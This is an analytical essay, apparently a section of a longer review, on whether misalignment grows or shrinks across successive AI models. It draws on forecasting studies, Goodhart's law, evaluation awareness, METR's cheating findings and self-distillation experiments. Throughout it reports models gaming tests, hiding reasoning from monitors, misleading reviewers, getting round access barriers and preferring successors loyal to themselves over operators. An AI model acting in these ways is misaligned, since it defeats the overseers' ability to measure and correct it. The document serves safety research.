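These forecasts covered up to about a thousand times more prompts than the tests contained. They can give more information than the 3/n limit, but only if the line stays straight beyond the data. The model and the kind of prompt stayed the same, so the results are not evidence about a successor.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how successor models would behave. They took real conversations between users and an OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to estimate how often the newer model would misbehave after release, in 20 categories of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and tested the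 method retrospectively on three earlier releases.

When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. Those figures cover only the categories that both methods could forecast; across all categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it failed a test that Williams and colleagues had preregistered, because its forecasts of the rates were no better overall than assuming no change since the previous release.

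The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

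That is encouraging for forecasts one release ahead. However, developers can run the simulation only after training the new model, and it could easily miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

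Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misbehaviour before training. They fine-tuned 17 models using 32 small datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour became more common. For each forecast, an AI auditor read the dataset and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with the target model's existing tendencies and how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged in other training runs.

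Chen and colleagues fitted the statistical model to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets left out of the fitting. Given one case where misbehaviour emerged and one where it didn't, the statistical model gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, 69.7% of its yes-or-no predictions were correct. It did about as well when the test models were chosen at random, so moving from weaker to stronger models seems to have reduced accuracy very little.

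The step in capability was small, though. The five strongest models included GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters, and all five were weaker than the AI systems that Chen and colleagues used as forecasters. The training sets had about 1,000 examples each, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real misbehaviour. Models did worse than chance when they forecast how training would change them. That may only show that the task is hard, but it is a reason not to rely on such predictions.

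### Larger models and longer tasks

Developers could extrapolate more easily if misalignment changed steadily with model size, but the evidence is mixed. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on their own answers. This made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, especially the larger ones.

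The evidence is mixed on whether a model's size affects emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that larger models may be more susceptible, in line with earlier work. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters showed no emergent misalignment.

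*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares larger and smaller models from the same families when they are under pressure to meet performance targets. In some cases the larger model broke safety constraints that the smaller one followed, and in others it was safer. The paper suggests that greater ability helps a model foresee the harm in a shortcut if training has made safety part of how it reasons about the task. Otherwise, the model may only get better at meeting the target. A trend under one training method might therefore reverse under another.

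A model's errors can be consistent, like those of a clock that is always ten minutes fast, or inconsistent, like those of a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models the same questions many times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share of their error became. The effect of model size varied. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the inconsistent share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest.

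Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly good news for succession, because inconsistent errors are less likely to push every successor in the same direction. Developers can also reduce inconsistent errors by averaging several attempts, unless the action is irreversible. But the study measured the share of errors that were inconsistent, which can rise even as the total number of errors falls, so it does not predict how much misalignment a successor will have.

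### Whether small steps are enough

Leike and others who favour the incremental approach can reply that nobody needs to forecast far ahead, because each small step stays close to conditions that developers have already tested. OpenAI's data partly support this reply. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which partly explains why it was hard to beat a forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, rates varied more within one release than between one release and the next. But in the categories that changed most, the change between releases was larger. Updates to the models' instructions complicate both comparisons.

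Smooth growth in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the plan 0.6% of the time. At 97% per step the figure is 5%, at 99% it is 37%, and at 99.5% it is 61%. A system that attempts only plans that are more likely to succeed than fail would not attempt this one until its success rate per step passed about 99.3%, so tests just below that level would show no attempts.

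A succession can fail even if the threshold never jumps. In the table above, the threshold fell by the same proportion every time, and the succession still failed after two generations of apparent progress. Smaller steps would give developers more chances to notice the problem, but only if they measured error relative to the threshold or could still go back once the error began to rise. An honest AI might warn them about the next change in conditions, but *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that the AI would be speculating about the consequences of most of the important changes, just as its developers would.

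### What would count as a break

Developers can decide in advance which results would show that a new system is outside the range their tests covered. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 by predicting that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Their audit after release found none. An unusually large forecast error would be another warning. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, so a 21-fold error needed an explanation, though the cause was mostly in the simulation.

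A new tool, permission or ability could count as a break even before anything went wrong, because conversations with older models may give the new system no chance to use it. This rule would be cautious, but if new generations came quickly, it might stop development at almost every one.

There is little evidence on how well people foresaw past failures. Conitzer, giving only his own impression, mentions several new safety failures in leading models over the last two years and is "not sure that we clearly anticipated them beforehand". His examples are the precise nature of recent hacking incidents and the tendency of reasoning models to "self-jailbreak", or talk themselves out of their own restrictions.

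Calculator hacking is a better-documented case. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI had a category for it. Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before that model's release. So once the model existed, developers could have detected the behaviour without having predicted it. But the behaviour was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that an audit would catch a rare failure.

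Calculator hacking is also a new form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers already knew about reward hacking in general, but that did not lead them to test for this form. A fair test of foresight would compare the failures that occurred with predictions recorded beforehand, including those that never came true.

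## What happens to alignment measures once they are used to certify

A test may predict misbehaviour well until developers make passing it a condition of release. They then have a reason to raise the score, and training may raise it without removing the misbehaviour. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The law applies to any *proxy*, a quantity people measure in place of one they can't, and every alignment test is a proxy.

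### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* form, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose developers train many candidate models whose true alignment varies as much as the random error in the test. If the top-scoring candidate is 10 points above average, they should expect only about 5 of those points to reflect true alignment. No imperfect measure avoids this, but developers who know how noisy a test is can allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI, suggests this is the easiest form to overcome.

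In the *extremal* form, the relationship between a measure and its target holds over the range people have observed but breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design range. Among today's models, those that report more of their own mistakes may be more honest, but a model selected for reporting as many as possible might invent some. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as especially frightening because the change is often sharp and comes with little or no warning.

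The *causal* form arises when developers act on the measure without affecting what it is meant to track. For example, careful models may often write that they should check with their overseers, but a model trained to write that sentence will write it whether or not it checks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. OpenAI still has to guard against this. In the tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company marks down long answers to health questions.

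The *adversarial* form requires an agent with aims of its own, such as a misaligned model that knows which test decides its release and behaves well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak to do this and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Four years later, METR (2026) disclosed that incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

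*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how common very large errors in the measure are. If such errors are much rarer than large real improvements, the top scorers will mostly be good models, but if they are more common, the top scorers will mostly be models that the test misjudges.

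*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can know how common those errors are, so nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. Researchers can find it in a laboratory by comparing the proxy with a score they trust more, but they have no such score for alignment. Because this argument rests on not knowing how common the errors are, it doesn't rule out that a good proxy might survive a lot of pressure.

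### Discarding and retraining

Developers who find a misaligned model can discard it or train it further until it passes. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are misaligned, and a detector catches 90% of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. It catches 18 and misses 2.

If the developers discard the 18, 82 models pass, and 2 of them (2.4%) are misaligned. Suppose the developers instead retrain the 18 until they all pass, and 9 become aligned while the other 9 only learn to fool the detector. All 100 models then pass, and 11 of them (11%) are misaligned, including the 2 that the detector originally missed. The detector and the candidates are the same in both cases, but with retraining the share of misaligned models among those that pass is more than four times as high.

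The retrained models also pass any repeat of the same test, which is the loss of evidence that Gillen warned about.

The one-half figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one in ten retrained models only learned to pass, 3.8% of the final models would be misaligned. If all of them did, the share would be 20%, the same as with no detector. Retraining does better than discarding only if fewer than about 2.4% of the retrained models are still misaligned, which is the share among models that passed without retraining. Retraining is attractive because developers who discard failures must train about 122 models to get 100 that pass.

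The calculation also assumes that candidates differ and that some are aligned. If a shared mistake makes every candidate misaligned, each still has a 10% chance of passing, and 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one that passes. Discarding the failures would then only affect how long developers keep trying, since any candidate that passed would also be misaligned.

Bowman's proposal to rewind training after a warning sign could resemble either policy. If developers go back to before the fault arose and remove its cause, they get something close to a new candidate. If they instead rewind a little and add training examples until the warning disappears, they are retraining against the detector, even if the training code never uses its score.

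### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can rise even when nobody trains a model on alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning used to make o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This part was meant to improve the model's abilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tasks. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere.

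Models also showed more of a broader habit on both kinds of test, which was to reason about how someone might grade or monitor them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming*. In some cases the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in this reasoning, and the researchers could identify these words only by reading many transcripts.

Recognising a test did not always make the model behave better. In one scenario it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. A scenario about falsifying logs is harder to interpret. Between the late stage of that training and the finished o3, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader.

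Newer models raise a similar problem. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and when OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. So the awareness that Astra wrote down does not explain its improvement, though awareness it didn't write down might.

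Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in writing in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing. OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated like tests it saw in training.

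Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether that is the case.

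Anthropic has reported similar findings about its own models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more written evaluation awareness than in earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, neither of which the model always put into words. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in that model, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common. This suggests a limited correction for evaluation awareness, in line with Leike's conclusion about Opus 4.5. But the suppression had less effect on awareness that the model did not write down, so the result may not show the full influence of awareness on behaviour.

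### Pressure on written reasoning

If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn of this, and see the same risk in training against probes of a model's internals.

OpenAI tries not to apply this pressure, which METR counts among the company's good safety practices. But restraint may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, yet Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped detection that way. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase in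 control. It found that the increase correlates with Astra's growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but it was still looking for an explanation.

This makes the encouraging result from the coding simulation harder to interpret, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there partly from the model's reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra could have received fewer partly because it was less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. Results that depend on actions alone, such as whether a model tried to get round a block, are more reassuring.

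### A measure of ability with the same fault

The problem is easier to see in tests of ability, where evaluators can often check whether a model solved the task. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal how METR would test the final one.

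| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates the highest into nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on long-term trends and on other scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

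METR found it mildly reassuring that the cheating was open, since a developer that catches these faults would probably also catch worse ones. It said it could become *more* worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then come from either a well-aligned model or one that hides its cheating, and METR says that telling them apart takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

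### What leaks back to the developer

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, which developers never use in training. OpenAI built two of its tests after it finished training Astra. In one, a model encounters a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of attempts at maximum effort and Astra in 19%. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on that test, so the improvement is good evidence that some of what Astra learned carries over to new situations.

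The same test will be weaker evidence about Astra's successor, because OpenAI now knows which situations to prepare it for. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how developers turn misbehaviour caught in use into new tests, then improve their models against those tests. Even pass-or-fail results reveal information about a test if developers receive them often enough. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one training recipe among about a million. Developers can check for this problem by holding back part of a test. OpenAI does this for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, by taking half of them from an attacking system that wasn't used to produce training data. If a model did much worse on that half, it would have learned to resist the familiar attacks but few others.

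Using several different kinds of measure, as Bowman proposes, would also help. In the retraining example, suppose a second detector also catches 90% of misaligned models, including those that learned to fool the first. Discarding the models it catches would reduce the misaligned share from 11% to about 1.2%. If the second detector relies on clues similar to the first's and catches only 20%, the share would still be 9%. Retraining a model because the second detector flagged it would weaken this protection, because developers would then have begun to train against that detector too. They could measure how much training against one detector weakens the others by trying it on an experimental model.

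Grading only a model's actions puts no direct pressure on its reasoning, so developers can keep the reasoning for checking. But this kind of grading can miss faults that look like honest mistakes. OpenAI points out that actions alone may not show whether a model did badly at safety research deliberately or because it lacked the ability. The reasoning can also still influence training through developers who read it, dislike what they find and change the training tasks. They may then keep the version whose reasoning looks best, which selects for good-looking reasoning even though no grader scores it.

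Outside evaluators can keep their tests secret and have less reason to want a model to pass, but they depend on the developer for access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

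A developer who gets a useful report from an outside evaluator also learns about the test. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The developer needs this information to fix the problem, but it also shows that clearer wording can nearly eliminate the failure without any change to the model. If the evaluator reported only a pass or a fail, the developer would learn less about the test but would also have less to guide repairs.

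All these remedies become harder to apply when each AI builds the next. To keep a test held out, people would also have to keep it from the AI building the next system, so they would have to write the test, run it and interpret the answers without that AI's help.

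## Experiments on whether misalignment grows or shrinks over generations

Audits and forecasts are indirect ways of finding the threshold. Researchers could also try to measure the basin's width directly, by running small successions of AIs and seeing in which ones misalignment shrinks over generations.

### How to measure basin width

The experiment would start with several versions of one model, each with a different amount of misalignment. Researchers could create these by varying the share of bad examples in the training data, then measure each version's misalignment with tests hidden from the models. Each version would do as much of the work of training its successor as it could, including writing the examples and checking the result. The successor would then train the next model, and so on for several rounds, with no human repairs. A version recovers if its descendants' misalignment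 keeps shrinking.

Suppose researchers test five starting levels of error. They don't know that errors follow the toy rule, with its threshold of 0.20. The error scale stops at 1.

| Starting error | After one round | After two | After three | Recovers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.000 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.113 | 0.063 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.488 | 1.000 | No |
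| 0.35 | 0.613 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No |

The researchers would learn that the threshold is between 0.15 and 0.25. If their test is accurate only to within 0.05, the interval widens to between 0.10 and 0.30, because the version that scored 0.15 could have started at 0.10 and the one that scored 0.25 could have started at 0.30. Developers using the same test could then be sure that a system is below the threshold only if it scored below 0.05.

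Testing more starting levels would narrow the interval only up to a point, because errors near the threshold change too little in three rounds for an imprecise test to detect.

Chance would also make the edge hard to locate. Suppose researchers run ten copies at each level, and 10, 10, 8, 3 and 0 of them recover. Interpolating between the third and fourth levels, the researchers would estimate that half the copies recover from a start of about 0.21. But developers need a level from which nearly every succession recovers, and ten recoveries out of ten at 0.10 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. To show that fewer than 1% fail, the researchers would need to run about 300 copies at that level and see all of them recover.

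Experiments on other kinds of change over generations suggest some precautions. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), each of ten generations starts from the same base model and learns from text that the previous generation wrote, so any change must pass through the text rather than through inherited weights. A basin experiment would need both runs like these and runs in which each generation inherits the previous one's weights, since a developer might build a successor either way. Researchers should also draw new random numbers for each generation. *Break Step* (2026) reports that reusing them added fast changes to what was otherwise a slow drift in five of eight models.

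In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight models on each other's text for five generations. They measured writing style, which drifted in the same direction in all the models. When human text made up a quarter or half of the training pool, the models drifted more slowly but along the same route. Liu and Han did not test alignment, but if it behaved similarly, some human involvement might delay a failure without preventing it.

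Simulations such as *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) can start from any level of alignment, but they have to assume the rules of inheritance that a basin experiment would be designed to discover. The training experiments and tests described below each cover only part of the protocol.

### Safe models that became unsafe by copying themselves

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied *recursive self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a request followed by a short cue, such as "Excellent", while the student is given only the request. Training adjusts the model so that its next-word probabilities without the cue match those with the cue. The adjusted model then becomes the teacher for the next update.

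They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. Each update used one request and one answer written by the model itself. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. With the cue "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. The cue "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's rate to 89%. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", left compliance about the same or reduced it.

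When the student wrote the answers instead of the teacher, the increase was smaller, and "Excellent" produced compliance rates of 47% to 57%.

The repetition seems essential. When the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise, and ordinary training on the same 20 safe answers slightly reduced it. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of those words, and that each update builds on the change before. Qwen3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% over 120 updates, an average relative fall of only about 2.6% per update. A developer who compared each model only with the one before could easily miss a change that small.

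The cue can also be ordinary. In another experiment, a second model played a friendly user who praised whatever the first model wrote, including its refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 55%. It reached as much as 64% when the user instead stated a preference for clear explanations before each answer. The models' scores in mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so ability tests would not have revealed the change.

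Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause misalignment in preliminary runs, but the researchers found others that did by using an already misaligned model to identify requests that would push the weights toward misalignment. Training on these raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%. A well-meaning developer would be unlikely to choose such requests by accident. Mixing random harmless requests with harmful ones usually reduced the damage without preventing it. Compliance fell to 14% in one case, where Qwen3 wrote its own answers as the student and only five of the 20 requests were harmful.

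The effect grew with model size. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Larger models respond more strongly to cues, which may explain the difference. The smaller models also started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse.

The reported figures come from near the worst point in each run. Models trained this way eventually produce nonsense, so the researchers excluded those with more than 5% nonsense answers, then used a separate set of questions to choose the most misaligned stage from the rest. The rise in misalignment is real, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point would often see a smaller one.

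Refusing harmful requests is also only a proxy for alignment. A model that obeys everyone would score badly on SORRY-Bench but might be easy to correct, and a model that would escape its overseers if it got the chance could still refuse every harmful request. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation between strict refusal and truthfulness. Different measures of harmful compliance can also give different results. After training on the selected harmless requests, Qwen3 complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful the answers are. A compliance rate of 97% therefore does not mean an alignment error of 0.97.

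The models also did very little of the work of building their successors. People chose the requests, the cues and the training method, and the models had no chance to notice and repair faults. The experiment is good evidence that leakage can accumulate when nobody checks for it, but it did not test self-correction.

### A different kind of basin

The term *safety basin* already has another meaning. In 2024 work that randomly changed models' weights, it referred to the region of weights around a model within which the model stays safe. Small changes left the models' refusals intact, but beyond a certain size the refusals broke down abruptly.

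That region is not a basin of attraction, because nothing pulls a model back to the centre. Its size shows how much random damage a model can tolerate, whereas the width of a basin depends on how the model's successors respond to an error.

A model with a wide safety basin can still become unsafe after repeated training. A hundred equal-sized changes to its weights move it a hundred times as far as one change if they all point in the same direction, but typically only about ten times as far if their directions are random. So if a cue pushes the weights in a similar direction at every update, the model could leave a basin that looked wide when researchers tested it with random changes.

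### A limit on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to set a limit on how far a system may drift while it improves itself. They tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. In each cycle the model answered, the system evaluated the answer, and the model tried again with a prompt based on the evaluation. These cycles improved the answers without retraining the model.

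After each cycle, the system compared the new answer with the original and calculated a drift score, a weighted average of changes in meaning (38%), the distribution of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). People labelled whether answers from a small set of calibration tasks had drifted substantially, and the researchers set the limit at 0.44, the score that best separated the two groups.

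Over up to 20 cycles, quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.354 in all three areas, below the limit. The model broke none of the fixed rules for programming or mathematics, but it broke those for truthfulness 170 times, and more than half of these violations involved making something up.

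The limit of 0.44 separates answers that people thought had changed a lot from those they thought had not. It doesn't estimate the basin's edge, because a large change can be an improvement. The score can also miss a serious change. If a new answer's meaning is unrelated to the original's, the meaning component is 0.5 and adds only 0.19 to the score, so the total could stay below 0.44 if the answer looked similar in other respects. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system misaligned from the beginning could pass, because they measure drift from the starting point.

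They also ran no comparison without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much the safeguards helped. The reported share of tasks on which the process converged is 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another, though both figures are apparently based on the same 173 tasks out of 189. The study does show that people can turn their judgements about drift into a numerical limit and monitor it automatically. Developers would still have to show that crossing the limit predicts misalignment.

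### What a model would choose for its successor

Christiano's argument depends on what an AI wants its successor to be like. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a small change in how a model describes itself affects what it wants in a successor. They trained versions of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" meant its weights, for example, while others learned that it meant their running process, model family, goal or preferences. They filtered the dialogues to remove any statement of what the model wanted or valued.

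They then told each version that it had developed a more capable successor and would soon retire. The retiring model had to choose whether to train the successor as its own continuation, make the successor obey it ahead of the operator, or make the successor follow the operator.

| What the model identifies with | Continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
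| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models mostly stopped choosing the operator when they identified with something that could survive in a successor, such as their model family, goal or preferences. Their weights and running process could not carry over. In a related scenario, the models could change the mix of examples that would teach the successor what it was. They increased the share that matched their self-description in 67% to 88% of cases.

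A third scenario did not offer the option of following the operator. Models without added training had to decide whether the successor would keep their preferences or get different ones, and they chose to keep theirs 98% of the time. The preference for the operator in the table may therefore depend on how researchers pose the question.

Hao and Ho's results suggest a form of leakage that would be hard to notice, since training that contains no goals or values can change a model's preferences about what to pass on. This isn't always harmful, because a well-aligned model's continuation might also be well aligned. But it weakens the mechanism that Christiano relied on, in which each system refers back to its overseers.

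The evidence is limited to answers chosen from a fixed list of options in hypothetical scenarios. No model built a successor. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs, and they did not test whether the effect survives further training. Misaligned goals can also carry over without retraining. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents passed them between sessions through stored memory.

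### Different starting points, identical training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to using graded starting levels. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own.

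The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text, raised the rate to 51%. Adding a similar amount about well-behaved systems reduced it to 9%.

All four models then received identical further training, including safety examples. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI. The difference remained after this one round of training, but we don't know whether more training would have removed it.

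The model that started out least aligned also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, two systems with similar errors could develop differently depending on how they acquired them, and researchers would need to vary the kind of misalignment as well as the amount. However, these models did not train each other, so the results concern a training process designed by people.

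### AI systems that repair other models

The strongest evidence for repair comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, one at a time in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read earlier results, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and received a score.

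To prevent misleading gains, the researchers combined three to five tests into each score so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the score to zero. They also kept a separate test hidden from the agents and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model. They rejected methods that made the target model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

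The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on the hidden tests and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Improving on only one test did not lead to gains on others, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

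The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none of them became the reported method for any failure. In a succession without human oversight, the AI systems would have to find and exclude such cheating themselves.

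In another test, which resembles succession more closely, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 chose this solution using the same automated audit that produced the score, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

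This suggests, encouragingly, that a model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But people chose the ten failures and supplied the audit, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the experiment stopped after one step. The work also covers only failures that researchers know how to measure, a limit that the title of Anthropic's blog version omits (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an agent to reduce known faults such as sycophancy and political bias.

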